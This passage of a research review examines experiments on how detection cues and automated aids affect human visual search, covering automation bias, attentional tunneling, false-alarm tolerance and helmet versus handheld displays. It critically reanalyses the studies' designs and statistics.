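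They selected about 79% of all targets, so they must have found only about 59% of the unmarked ones. This could be tunneling, but the study had no unaided condition, and the marks may have helped them find marked targets without causing them to miss more unmarked ones. Unaided analysts in the 2007 experiment found 58% to 69% of targets in similar images. This rough comparison suggests that much of the gap between marked and unmarked targets came from extra success on the marked ones.

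Nine of the analysts also did a short version of the task with an eye tracker. They looked at marked targets for 3.6 seconds on average and unmarked ones for 2.7, and at marked distractors for 3.3 seconds and unmarked ones for 2.2. They never looked at 52 of the vehicles, about 6% of the total, though they had been told to examine every one. They skipped marked vehicles as often as unmarked ones, whereas tunneling on the marks should have made them skip mostly unmarked ones. They skipped more vehicles when a window of reference pictures was open beside the image, and some returned to vehicles they had already inspected, so losing their place seems a better explanation than tunneling.

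These analysts worked at their own pace, but SAIP's users would have much less time. According to Novak and colleagues, a target report normally took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes, and SAIP's developers wanted two analysts and a supervisor to produce one in five minutes. That would cut the labor per report from about 240 person-minutes to 15. Under that pressure, analysts would probably leave well over 6% of the vehicles unexamined.

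### How many false alarms people can tolerate

The three studies on which See and colleagues based their limit of four boxes disagree. In a radar simulation by Jauer and colleagues (1986), operators working without cues designated the right target with a probability of 0.67. The probability rose to 0.93 with cueing software that produced no false alarms, and to 0.90 with one false alarm per image. With three, it was 0.67 again, so the cues had no benefit. Jauer and colleagues recommended at most one false alarm per image.

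In Fulkerson (1980), people searched radar images for missile sites, depots, convoys or armoured battalions, using software that always marked the target along with one, four or eight false alarms. They were faster and more accurate than unaided searchers only when there was a single false alarm. Fulkerson concluded that four false alarms were acceptable because results with four did not differ significantly from results with one. The inference is weak, because results with four did not differ significantly from unaided search either. In a questionnaire, participants found more than four false alarms distracting and, oddly, too few disconcerting.

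The two sets of results look more alike when expressed as positive predictive value, the percentage of cues that mark real targets. Both experiments found a clear benefit at 50%, with one target and one false alarm. With three false alarms the value is 25%, assuming that Jauer's software always marked the target, and with four it is 20%. Neither experiment showed a clear benefit at those levels. Setter and colleagues found no gain even at 50%, but their images held many targets and their analysts were experts, so the percentage needed for a benefit probably varies with the task.

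In the third study, *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, Becker, Hayes and Gorman (1991) showed people infrared images with symbols from an emulated aid and asked them to rate its tactical value. The aid found 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the targets and produced between 0.167 and 1.5 false alarms per square degree of scene. Participants rated none of the 16 combinations of detection and false-alarm rates much above 60 out of 100. Only two scored above 50, and in both the aid found at least 70% of the targets with no more than one false alarm per image. A second experiment cut false alarms to 0.067 per square degree, but this did not raise the ratings. The ratings measure how acceptable people found the aid, which may differ from how much it would help them.

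According to See and colleagues, this literature favours aids that find at least 70% of targets with four or fewer false alarms per image. They suggest that their own software, which found 67%, fell just short. Jauer's result with three false alarms does not fit this pattern. The hit rate of See and colleagues' software may have mattered less than the three or four false boxes on every map.

### Naming ships, and the question of speed

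In another group of studies, the aid suggested what an object was, and participants did not have to search for it. According to See and colleagues, Weisgerber and Savage (1990) showed people infrared images of seven classes of ship at three distances. Participants identified 126 images alone and 126 with an aid that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time and that they could overrule. They were more accurate with the aid at every level of reliability, and most of all at 90%. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with a limit of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds per image. Accuracy again rose with the aid's reliability, but only the 70% and 90% aids significantly improved on unaided performance. The time limit did not affect accuracy.

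The two studies disagree about whether a 50% accurate aid helps, but it plausibly could. With seven classes, a random guess is right one time in seven, so an aid that is right half the time provides information. On a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer, an aid with the same accuracy may provide none.

Adams (1991) used a similar task with aids that were 60% or 90% accurate and found the largest gain when the aid was good and the image badly distorted. This gain would carry over to practice only if real aids still work on bad images. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* describes a later experiment in which the aid became less accurate as visibility worsened. In it, 98 students judged the class and heading of ships seen through a simulated periscope. The aid's overall accuracy was 50%, but it was always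 right in clear weather, right half of the time in haze and never right in fog, when a student would most want help.

The results for speed also differ. Fulkerson's participants were faster with good cues. In Kibbe and Weisgerber's experiment, the best aid saved only about 0.3 seconds compared with unaided work, which was not a significant difference. Entin and Entin (1997), who had people look for target silhouettes in distorted scenes, found that decisions took about 25% longer with an aid. Differences between the tasks may explain much of this variation. Fulkerson's cues shortened a search, whereas a picture of a single ship requires no search, so a label can save little time. Entin and Entin's participants had to call up the aid's supporting information, a step that unaided participants did not have.

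### People and present-day detectors

Detectors have improved greatly since these experiments, but organisations' use of imagery has changed less. According to SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), US intelligence and defence organisations still rely mainly on people to interpret it. Several recent studies measure either the detector alone or users' impressions of it, so they don't show how accurate the user and detector are together.

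Norwegian People's Aid's *AI and Non-Technical Survey* studies actual searches for evidence of landmines in drone images of Ukraine. The organisation compared manual analysis with analysis assisted by software called SpotlightAI, using a six-week quasi-experiment in 2025 and records from November 2023 to February 2025. It examined how accurately analysts detected evidence and how many person-hours they needed to identify a confirmed hazardous area. The assisted work was not significantly faster in absolute terms. Because the quasi-experiment lacked full random assignment, differences between areas or staff could have influenced the results, much as differences between maps did in the radar experiment.

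*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in virtual reality. Participants watched the view from a simulated drone flying at 25 metres and had about two and a half seconds to respond after an aiming mark appeared. The aid advised them by changing the mark's colour. One version gave advice immediately and was right 78% of the time. The other was right 90% of the time but took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, leaving participants between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds to act. Participants then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Because the versions differed in both speed and accuracy, a difference in how people used them would not show whether speed or accuracy was responsible.

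In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants did a simulated drone triage task with and without an AI assistant. They reported less workload with the assistant and gave it a mean trust rating of 4.64, with a median of 4.50. Such ratings are hard to interpret without the participants' accuracy. The volunteers studied by See and colleagues also felt better about their answers when the map had boxes on it, but they were no more accurate.

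Other recent work compares people with software instead of combining them. *High-resolution thermal infrared dataset for airborne person detection in SAR missions* (SAR here means search and rescue) compares five experienced rescuers and five novices with the researchers' best detector. Each participant searched a different set of 200 thermal drone images for people. Random selection and the large number of images make differences between the sets less of a problem than they were with the 20 radar maps, but with five people in each group, a participant given a hard set could still be mistaken for a poor searcher.

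Comparisons of this kind can show whether people and detectors make different mistakes, which matters because a person can best correct an aid whose errors they don't share. People working alone tend to miss targets. In *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (Blushtein-Livnon, Svoray and Dorman, 2024), experts and non-experts outlined small solar panels in aerial images, and in every condition they overlooked real panels more often than they marked false ones. The Israeli analysts' unaided criterion was also cautious, at between 0.1 and 0.4.

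Current detectors can fail in the same way, by missing people. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of detector on two sets of drone images for search and rescue, with each detector's threshold fixed in advance on clean images, as it would be in the field. In the extreme low-light condition, all three found nobody in either set, and no choice of threshold changed this. Under other kinds of degradation, the boxes that remained mostly stayed on the person, so the main failure was missing boxes rather than misplaced ones. The volunteers who saw four boxes on pine trees had some sign that the software was performing poorly, and their confidence was low. An operator looking at a dark image with no boxes may have no such sign, because an image of an empty field would also have no boxes.

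System design can make these misses harder to catch. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search in which one operator supervises several drones and approves each suspected target. If the neural network's confidence exceeds an upper threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator. If it exceeds only a lower threshold, the drone scans the object further and sends a temporary alert, which the operator can examine if free. A person who scores below the lower threshold triggers no alert, so the operator will find them only by happening to watch that drone's video at the right moment.

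## Mission simulations in which some targets are marked and others are not

The gap between marked and unmarked targets in the 2008 radar study could mean that the marks helped with marked targets, drew attention away from unmarked ones, or both. Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and their colleagues at the University of Illinois designed a search task that separates these two effects.

Participants look for several ordinary kinds of target, some with a cue and some without. Occasionally a rarer and more important target, which never has a cue, appears near an ordinary one. If people find this rare target less often next to a cued target than next to an uncued one, the cue hinders the search as well as helping it. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) used the same pairing with headsets a quarter of a century later.

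### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, used this design in a simulated scouting mission. Eight participants were Army personnel, and eight were graduate students or staff at the university. Each sat in the middle of a ten-foot room with hilly terrain on its walls and wore glasses that overlaid green symbols on a 60° window, to imitate a helmet-mounted display. Some trials had cues, which were always correct. An arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a reticle, a mark like a gunsight, once the target came into view.

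When participants found a target, they pressed a button, identified it as friend or foe if it was a tank or a soldier, and gave its compass bearing. While searching, they also had to watch a bar growing across the display and press another button in time to "jam" an enemy tracker. The rare target was a nuclear device. Yeh and colleagues made it contrast more with the terrain than the other targets did, and told participants that reporting it took priority over reporting anything else.

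| Target | Share of trials | Cue | How often participants found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 30% | Always | Nearly always |
| Soldier | 30% | Never | Nearly always |
| Land mine | 30% | On half of the mines | Over 90%, with or without a cue |
| Nuclear device near a tank | 10% for both kinds of device trial | On the tank only | 53% |
| Nuclear device near a soldier | (included above) | None | 72% |

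Cues helped participants find land mines much faster but didn't significantly change how many they found. Participants would nearly always have found the mines without cues. On the trials with a nuclear device, the cues seem to have made participants miss almost one device in five.

Low expectations of finding a device probably don't explain this drop in performance. Each block of 20 trials contained two devices. If one was near a tank and the other near a soldier, 10 trials had an arrow and 10 did not, with one device in each group. Participants therefore had no reason to expect fewer devices in scenes with an arrow.

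Differences between tanks and soldiers may explain part of this effect. Yeh and colleagues measured how much cues helped with ordinary targets by comparing cued mines with uncued mines, because tanks and soldiers look different. They could not make the same comparison for the device, because it never appeared near a mine. Tanks might have been easier to find than soldiers even without an arrow, or might have held people's gaze for longer. Placing the device next to both cued and uncued mines would have removed this doubt.

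Chance is a less likely explanation. The same people contributed to both percentages, and the test statistic for the difference, F(1, 12) = 15.51, gives a standard error of about 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 points, so the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain even for these 16 people in this simulation.

Soldiers and civilians showed the same trends, but soldiers did better on a memory test at the end of each block, in which participants chose the picture that showed the targets in the right places. They apparently did better because they remembered positions by terrain features, such as a tank on a hill, but this skill did not keep them from missing devices.

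### Which target people find first

Each trial ended when the participant reported an object, so someone who found the tank first and reported it could not also report the device. The result may therefore depend on which of the two objects people noticed first.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let N be the chance per second of noticing the nuclear device and P the chance per second of noticing the ordinary target near it, and suppose that both stay constant and that participants report whichever they notice first. Then

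chance of reporting the device = N / (N + P)

The figure of 72% near soldiers means that N is about 2.6 times P, while the 53% near tanks means that it is about 1.1 times P. If the device was equally noticeable in both cases, tanks must have been about 2.3 times as quick to find as soldiers. That is plausible, since detection times in the experiment ranged from 5 to 15 seconds and cues greatly reduced them.

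The model also predicts response times. Devices that take a long time to notice go unrecorded because the participant has already reported something else. Reported devices should therefore have shorter response times than ordinary targets, and the times should be shortest near cued tanks, where participants have the least time to notice the device before reporting the tank. Yeh and colleagues found both patterns and described the combination of faster and less frequent detection as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A race between two targets would produce the same combination even if participants made no such trade-off.

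If this is right, the cue made people miss devices by ending their search sooner, which is the early-stopping explanation of tunneling, and their attention need not have narrowed. However, the device was always within 15° of the tank or soldier, so anyone who turned to face the tank would normally have had the device in front of them too, with higher contrast than the tank. Participants still missed nearly half of these devices, which counts against the early-stopping explanation. They also missed 28% of the devices near soldiers, so people could evidently overlook a device in front of them even when there was no cue.

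A real scout doesn't stop looking after reporting one tank, so the one-report rule probably makes the harm from marking only some targets look larger than it would be in the field. The radar analysts whose eye movements were tracked had to examine every vehicle, and they skipped marked and unmarked ones equally often.

### Cues that are sometimes wrong

The cues in the scouting mission were always right, so participants had good reason to follow them. Yeh and colleagues point out that the experiment could not show whether a false cue would mislead soldiers, and cite a 1997 study by Conejo and Wickens on that question. In a related 1999 study, Wickens, Conejo and Gempler found that pilots followed cues that misdirected them, even though they knew the cues could be wrong.

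A pilot can know that an aid makes errors without knowing which cues are wrong, so following a wrong cue isn't necessarily automation bias. If 80% of the cues are right and the pilot can't tell the marked object from a real target at that distance, following every cue is the most accurate policy available, even though it means following every wrong one. Following a wrong cue is a mistake when the pilot could have seen that the object was wrong, or could have flown closer at little risk. Pilots who know the cues are fallible should therefore check more of the cues they can check, and a count of wrong cues followed doesn't measure whether they do.

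In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) then varied the aid's reliability within the rare-target design. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain viewed from a simulated drone. They also had to relate the ground in view to a map (a terrain-association task). Half of them steered, and the other half watched a route that one of the steerers had flown. The cues were either 100% or 75% reliable, and the scenes came in two levels of detail.

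Cues again helped participants find expected targets and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only 75% reliable, participants gained less from them but found more of the unexpected targets next to cued objects.

This result indicates that tunneling is not purely a reflex and depends at least partly on what people believe about the cue or how they use it. An arrow is just as conspicuous when it is right three times in four as when it is always right, so reliability should have made no difference if the arrow's appearance alone captured attention.

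People may have spent more time looking at the scene because they had to examine the cued object for longer before accepting it, or abandon it when it turned out to be wrong. The result therefore does not show that they consciously widened their search because they trusted the cue less. In the model above, if unreliability reduced the cued tank's advantage over the soldier from 2.3 times as quick to 1.5 times as quick, the chance of reporting the device would rise from 53% to about 63%, even if the device were no more noticeable. The same delay could explain both why the cue helped less with cued targets and why it interfered less with noticing the device.

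The drone experiment could help to separate these explanations because some of its cues were wrong. If participants missed targets because they stopped searching early, they should have missed more after correct cues than after false ones. If trust in the cues was the cause, lower trust should have helped them find more rare targets even on trials where the cue was right and they accepted it quickly.

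These findings don't justify making an aid less reliable. Suppose that 10 of every 100 cued scenes also contain a rare target, and that less reliable cues raise the detection rate for rare targets from 53% to 63%. People would then find one more rare target per 100 scenes. If "75% reliable" means that a quarter of the cues are on the wrong thing, those scenes would also contain 25 wrong cues. This trade could be worthwhile if the rare target is a nuclear weapon, but telling people to keep searching would be a way to gain the same target with far fewer drawbacks.

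### Scene detail, steering and trust

People depended more on fully reliable cues when the scenes were more detailed. Yeh and Wickens found that neither scene detail nor steering directly influenced trust in the display, although a lifelike image might be expected to increase trust by making the whole system seem more credible.

*Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) attributes the effects of scene detail to visibility. Targets were harder to see in more detailed scenes, so searching without help became less attractive. This fits the idea that people's use of an aid depends on the difference between their trust in it and their confidence in themselves, since detail could lower self-confidence without changing trust in the aid. Real terrain is usually more cluttered than simulated terrain, so experiments in simple scenes may understate how much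 people will depend on an accurate aid outdoors.

A developer who compared only the trust ratings from a plain and a realistic simulation could therefore miss that people depended on the aid more in the realistic one.

Steering had an effect mainly when the cues were unreliable, which Yeh attributes to the attention steering takes up. This agrees with the attentional account of automation bias, in which competing tasks do most harm when there is an error to catch. In the scouting mission, by contrast, performance on the jamming task was no worse with cues than without them. Yeh and colleagues suspected that the task was too easy to be a useful measure.

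### Helmet displays and handheld ones

A cue on a helmet display overlays the scene, so designers hoped that people could use it without looking away from the terrain. Yeh and colleagues tested two versions in the scouting mission, with eight people using each. In the world-referenced version, the reticle lay on the target and the compass scale followed the real horizon as the head moved. In the screen-referenced version, the symbols stayed in a fixed place on the display, and the reticle meant only that the target was somewhere in view.

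Yeh and colleagues state in their summary that the world-referenced display reduced tunneling somewhat, but their detailed results support this only weakly. Participants with the world-referenced display found more of the devices near soldiers (p = 0.05), but those trials had no cue that could cause tunneling. They also found more of the devices near the cued tanks, but that difference was not significant. The researchers suggest that symbols that move with the terrain help people attend to the display and the scene as a whole, which seems to describe the result better than a reduction in tunneling does.

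With the world-referenced display, however, participants made more mistakes in telling friend from foe, and the Army personnel took 0.6 seconds longer to decide. Participants had to judge which way a tank or soldier was facing. Yeh and colleagues had warned that a reticle on top of a tank might hide this, but they did not settle on a cause, and the target soldiers had no reticle on them. All participants also took longer to give a bearing, because the compass scale left the display whenever they looked down. Accuracy in telling friend from foe stayed above 90%, but in combat a small increase in those errors could matter more than a few seconds saved in the search.

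In a second experiment, the same researchers compared the world-referenced helmet display with a handheld one. Cueing interfered less with finding unexpected targets when the display was handheld. People had to look down to read the cue and then up to find the target, which may have kept them from fixing their attention on a mark in the scene. It may also just have slowed them down, giving them more time to notice the unexpected target.

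In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared helmet-mounted and handheld displays more closely, using a display with little besides the cue in one experiment and a display full of information in the other. With the sparse display, the helmet version was better for finding cued targets, because the time saved by not looking down outweighed the clutter in front of the eyes. It had no such advantage for uncued targets. When the helmet display also contained information irrelevant to the task, participants detected targets less well than with the handheld display, and this disadvantage grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

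So the helmet display is better for a single arrow, and the handheld display is better for a screen full of unit positions, messages and status bars. Clutter and tunneling both cause people to miss unmarked targets, but in different ways. Symbols can cover a small target or make it harder to pick out, even for someone who is searching the right place and ignoring the cue. A designer can fix this by deleting symbols, but that won't help someone who stops searching after finding the cued target.

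The two experiments also varied how precisely the cue pointed. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), an earlier account of what appear to be the same experiments, reports that cues still helped overall and that performance fell slightly when the error exceeded 7.5°. An arrow that is 7.5° off points about 130 metres to one side of a target a kilometre away. The small decline suggests that an approximate direction provides much of a cue's value, at least where people can recognise the target once they are looking in roughly the right area.

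Participants with imprecise cues also spread their attention more widely on trials after the aid had unexpectedly failed. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to "undertrust", which implies that people trusted the aid less than it deserved, but it is sensible to look around more after seeing an imprecise aid fail. This change is also the best sign in this group of studies that experience of an aid's errors affects how people search, since it followed a failure and wasn't simply a response to a slower cue.

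Most of the other results are compatible with a simpler rule, that people tunnel less when they have more time with the scene before settling on the cued target. Unreliable cues reduced tunneling but helped less. Handheld displays also reduced it, but people found cued targets more slowly with them than with a sparse helmet display. In both cases, people probably had more time with the scene before they settled on the cued target. To show that a display reduces tunneling in some other way, researchers would have to compare displays with which people find the cued target equally fast.

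### Tunneling or a reasonable choice of priorities

People who skip part of a search may have decided that the rest isn't worth the time. The instructions for the scouting mission gave the device priority over the tank, so anyone who saw both and reported the tank was disobeying. But the instructions did not say how long to keep looking for a device that was probably absent, so participants could stop searching early without disobeying.

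One in ten trials with an arrow had a device, and participants missed it in 47% of those trials. After finding a cued target, they therefore had roughly a 5% chance of having left a device unnoticed. If a thorough look around took ten seconds, finding each additional device would have taken more than three minutes of searching on average. That is a long time for a volunteer with dozens of scenes to get through, but a scout who might otherwise miss a nuclear weapon would have good reason to spend it.

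The corresponding chance after finding an uncued target was only about 3%, because those participants had already searched more of the scene and noticed more of the devices. People who divided their effort sensibly should therefore have searched for longer after finding a cued target than after finding an uncued one. Any extra searching they did wasn't enough to close the gap. This suggests that finding the cued target gave people a sense of having finished, and that the cue did more than reveal their existing priorities. The argument isn't conclusive, since a participant who considered even a 5% chance too small to bother with would have stopped in both cases and produced the same gap.

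The device was also not very rare. It appeared in one trial in ten, and participants knew about it in advance and practised with it. Each person probably saw about 20. (A literal reading of the procedure gives 40, but the memory test statistics fit 20 better.) Operators in the field may go for months without meeting the most important target, and are likely to expect it much less. That would increase misses, while the freedom to keep searching after the first find would reduce them, so 53% is a poor guide to performance on a real patrol.

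Small samples limit the display comparisons most. Each person's score was based on ten devices near tanks, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. With eight people per display, two displays would have to differ by roughly 17 points to be statistically significant, and by more if people's real abilities also differed. A world-referenced reticle could therefore have halved the harm from cueing without producing a significant difference. The comparison between cued and uncued trials is much stronger because each person served as their own control.

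The main finding recurred in the drone experiment, with different people and a different task. This is reassuring, but the same small group of researchers ran both experiments with similar simulated terrain, so the experiments could share a flaw. A further experiment could let participants report both objects and end each scene only when they declare it clear, so that finding the tank first would not automatically mean missing the device. Researchers could then raise the reward for finding a device and see whether people search longer after a cued target. If the reward closes the gap between 53% and 72%, the participants had been choosing where to direct their effort. If they search longer and still miss more devices near cued tanks, the cue has an effect that they cannot easily overrule.

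## Headset and eye-tracking experiments on wrong and missing cues

Augmented-reality headsets overlay graphics on the wearer's view of their surroundings, so researchers can test cues on people searching among real objects instead of simulated terrain. Warden, Wickens and colleagues did this in *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, using the 32-object experiment mentioned earlier, in which the cues were always correct. They suspected that participants had followed the arrow without comparing the object it pointed to with the one they were looking for, but the results could not confirm this because people usually give the same answer whether or not they check a correct cue.

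### A wrong arrow in a room of 48 objects

Warden and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in 2023 with some wrong cues. They recruited 57 psychology students and excluded one who performed at chance. Each student sat facing 48 objects placed on the floor, a table and a shelf across a 180° arc. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks. The headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds, and the student then looked for that object, fixed their gaze on it and pressed a button. Students searched without help and with the same three cues as before: the arrow, the overhead map and the picture, which stayed in view.

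The cues were always right for half of the students. For the other 28, they were wrong on two of the 12 trials with each cue (17%). On those trials, the pictured object was not in the room. The arrow and the map led to a lookalike that differed from it in two respects, such as colour and shape, and the correct response was to select a plain blue block that stood for "not present". The instructions warned these students, partly in capital letters, that the cues might be unreliable. No students received feedback during the test.

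| Group with some wrong cues | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the cue was right | 89% | 80% |
| Correct answers when the cue was wrong | 13% | 43% |
| Average time for correct answers when the cue was wrong | 41 s | 52 s |
| Average time for incorrect answers when the cue was wrong | 11 s | 38 s |

Results with a wrong map were almost the same as with a wrong arrow.

For the picture, the paper gives the accuracy plotted in its graph as 43%, but then says that students correctly chose the blue block on 57% of these trials. The 43% is almost certainly right, and the 57% must be the share of wrong answers. Warden and colleagues also report an error rate of about 60% with the picture, and they say that students overrode wrong cues 23% of the time overall, which is the average of 13%, 13% and 43%.

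Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right and 13% of the time when it was wrong. If most of the 87% of answers that were wrong in the second case were the lookalike, students accepted the arrow almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Still, they didn't follow it every time. Students whose arrow was always right, and who had been told so, scored only 92%, when following every arrow would have given 100%. Some of them were evidently checking the arrow against their memory of a picture they had seen for five seconds, but such checks did little to separate the target from its lookalike.

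Students also took about 30 seconds longer when they overrode the arrow than when they followed it. Warden and colleagues estimate that students took about 0.4 seconds to inspect an object, so the extra time would cover about 75 inspections, or one and a half tours of the room. The 41-second average for overriding the arrow is rough because it comes from only about seven trials (13% of 56). Those trials would be enough to raise the average time for wrong arrows by about four seconds. Warden and colleagues interpret that slower average as a sign of hesitation, but most of the students may not have hesitated.

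### How much of this was automation bias

Warden and colleagues estimate automation bias by taking the error rate without cues, which they put at about 30%, as a baseline and attributing any errors above it to blindly following the cue. By this estimate, automation bias explains about half of the errors with the picture and most of the errors with the arrow.

When the object was missing from the room, the picture still accurately showed what the student had just studied. Students who had the picture and no arrow to mislead them still gave the wrong answer 57% of the time. A false direction can't have caused those errors. Lookalikes are hard to tell apart, and people who expect a target to be there may be reluctant to say that it isn't. The error rate with the arrow was 87%, so the false direction may account for only about 30 of those percentage points.

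A better baseline would be the students' accuracy without a cue when the target was missing. The experiment probably included such trials, since it had eight lookalikes, two for each of the four conditions. But Warden and colleagues give only one figure for unaided accuracy, 65%.

Over all 12 trials, people in the group with some wrong cues were still slightly more accurate with the arrow than with the picture (about 76% correct against 74%), and about 15 seconds faster. If people kept behaving the same way, they would be more accurate with the picture once the arrow was right less than about 77% of the time. Warden and colleagues interpret their results as an example of a more general trade-off, in which the automation that helps most when it is right does the most harm when it is wrong. The comparison of arrow and picture is weak evidence for this, because only the arrow gave false information.

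### Arrows from a real detector

Experimenters who script the cueing errors themselves may choose mistakes that no real detector would make. In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, the researchers secretly play the part of the machine. Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, replaced the scripted errors with those of a working detector. Raikwar's dissertation, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024), describes the system. A camera on the headset sent images to YOLOv5-Nano, a small object-detection network that the researchers had trained entirely on computer-generated pictures of the block objects.

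Twenty-five people searched with the detector's arrow, which was right 88.9% of the time, and 28 searched with an arrow that was always right. Everyone looked for the same 40 objects with and without an arrow. The researchers told both groups that the system could fail.

| Arrow | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Time without it | Time with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 88.5% | 98.8% | 9.2 s | 3.7 s |
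| From the detector | 89.6% | 90.7% | 9.7 s | 8.3 s |

The detector and the unaided people were each right about 89% of the time, and people using the detector did hardly any better. They could have done much better if each had corrected the other's errors, but people followed 88 of the 112 wrong arrows (79%).

This is stronger evidence of automation bias than the result with scripted errors, because the target was in the room and the same people usually found it without help. But the detector may have failed mostly on objects that people also confuse, in which case unaided accuracy on those objects would have been below 89.6%. The researchers could have checked this, since everyone also searched for every object unaided, but they report only the overall average.

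Raikwar reports accuracy of 90.7% overall, 88.3% when the detector's arrow was right and 33.1% when it was wrong. These figures can't all be correct, because the overall figure is higher than both of the others. About 98% with correct arrows would fit. The 33.1% is also uncertain. If people followed 88 of the 112 wrong arrows, they were right on at most 24 (21%), although averaging each person's accuracy could give a higher figure.

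Raikwar also concludes that the bias was worse with a real detector than with scripted errors. The dissertation's own comparison suggests the opposite, since accuracy with a wrong cue was 31% for the real detector and 15% for the scripted errors. Someone who doubted the detector's arrow could go on to find the real target, whereas Warden and colleagues' students had to make sure there was no target.

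People took an average of 16.3 seconds to respond when the arrow was wrong and 7.3 seconds when it was right, which suggests that many doubted the wrong arrows. Raikwar proposes that some people noticed the mismatch, searched for the target, failed to find it as their memory of the picture faded, and then went back to the arrow. If so, attention was only part of the problem, because some people followed the aid despite seeing evidence against it, as in the space-capsule experiments.

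Correct arrows from the detector also saved less time (searches averaged 7.3 seconds) than the arrow that was always right (3.7 seconds). Raikwar attributes the general slowing to caution, but the equipment could also explain it. The always-right arrow used the stored position of every object, whereas the detector's camera covered only about 69° of a 180° scene, so it often could not point to the target until the wearer had turned towards it. A real detector in a headset would have the same limitation even if it never made a mistake.

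### Targets without a cue

Experiments with wrong cues test whether people will reject what an aid shows them. It is harder to establish whether a cue makes people overlook something else, and the results vary more.

*Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) reports three experiments using a video game based on military overwatch, in which a soldier watches an area for threats. Players clicked on any threat they saw. Cues marked some of the common threats but never a rare one. Nicoll measured inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else, by how often players missed the rare threat.

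In the first experiment, each player did as many trials with cues as without, and the rare threat appeared repeatedly. The cues helped players deal with the marked threats and drew a lot of attention to them. Players tended to do worse on unmarked threats when there were cues, but the difference was not reliable.

In the second experiment, each player played in only one condition and met the rare threat only once. Nicoll also added a condition with uninformative cues, which did not help players find the threats. Players missed the rare threat more often with either kind of cue than with none. The third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. Informative cues gave much the same results as before, but players with uninformative cues now did about as well as players without cues.

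Surprise probably explains part of the difference between the first two experiments. Players who have met the rare threat several times know to look for it. But participants in the 1998 scouting mission also knew about the nuclear device, and the cues still seemed to make them miss it. Their trials ended with the first report, whereas Nicoll's players could click on one threat and then another. If the one-report rule caused much of the impairment in the scouting mission, that would help explain why cues did not reliably impair detection in the first overwatch experiment.

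The uninformative cues test whether conspicuous marks capture attention even when they are useless. These cues did harm on the desktop but not in virtual reality. Nicoll concludes that irrelevant cues act as clutter and that the effect of clutter depends on the setting.

Warden also tested whether cues make people miss uncued targets in all three experiments of the 2024 dissertation, which used a wide desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. They generally followed wrong cues, and did so slightly more often when two cues agreed, such as an arrow giving the rough direction and an outline around the object. The results suggested that cues made people miss the priority target more often, as predicted, but the trend was too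 weak to rule out chance.

*Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (2025) used a similar task in a headset, with 35 participants and a scene 157° wide. The priority target resembled a roadside bomb and appeared on 17% of trials. Participants could select both the priority target and the routine one, which removes the main difficulty with the scouting mission. Single cues that were always right shortened the search by about 4 seconds and cut errors by about 19 percentage points. Pairs of cues improved performance further, mainly when the target lay outside the headset's narrow display area.

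The paper gives no separate detection rate for the bomb, and the design could have provided only a weak test of whether cues caused people to miss it. Of each person's 144 trials, about 24 had a bomb and only 12 had no cue. The baseline was therefore only about two bomb trials without a cue per person.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, describes a surgical experiment with a smaller sample but a more dramatic result. Some participants used images of the patient's anatomy as a guide during a surgical task. Without guidance, 9 out of 10 people noticed an unexpected surgical clip. With three kinds of augmented-reality overlay, 2, 4 and 4 out of 10 noticed it, and with guidance on a separate screen, 4 out of 10 did. The guidance also made people faster and more precise. Groups of ten are too small for comparing the overlays with one another, but the total for the guided groups,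 14 out of 40, is far below 9 out of 10. Having an overlay in front of the eyes can't be the only cause, since most people who used the separate screen also missed the clip.

Headset graphics can have a similar effect without marking any target. In *On the Go with AR*, Kim, Bullock and colleagues (2025) had people walk through an indoor space looking for real and virtual "gems". When they filled the space with virtual decoration, fewer people were aware of a conspicuous model of Godzilla. An experiment that compares a cluttered display of cues with an empty one may therefore measure the effects of clutter as well as tunneling.

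### Looking and recognising

Research on radiologists divides missed targets into search errors, where the person never looks at the target, and recognition errors, where they look at it briefly and move on. An eye tracker could find the neglected ground if cues cause search errors, but the record of eye movements will look thorough if cues cause recognition errors.

Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, in *Errors in Visual Search*, used eye tracking to find out which kind of search error can be prevented by marking items. In their first experiment, 20 students searched for a letter T among Ls on a mottled background, and a yellow square surrounded every letter on half of the displays. The squares didn't indicate which letter was the T, but they reduced misses when the T was very faint. People's gaze landed closer to the letters and stayed there more briefly, and the remaining misses seemed to be mostly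 recognition errors. Li and colleagues conclude that the squares guided people to places they would otherwise have skipped, but didn't make them better at recognising what was there.

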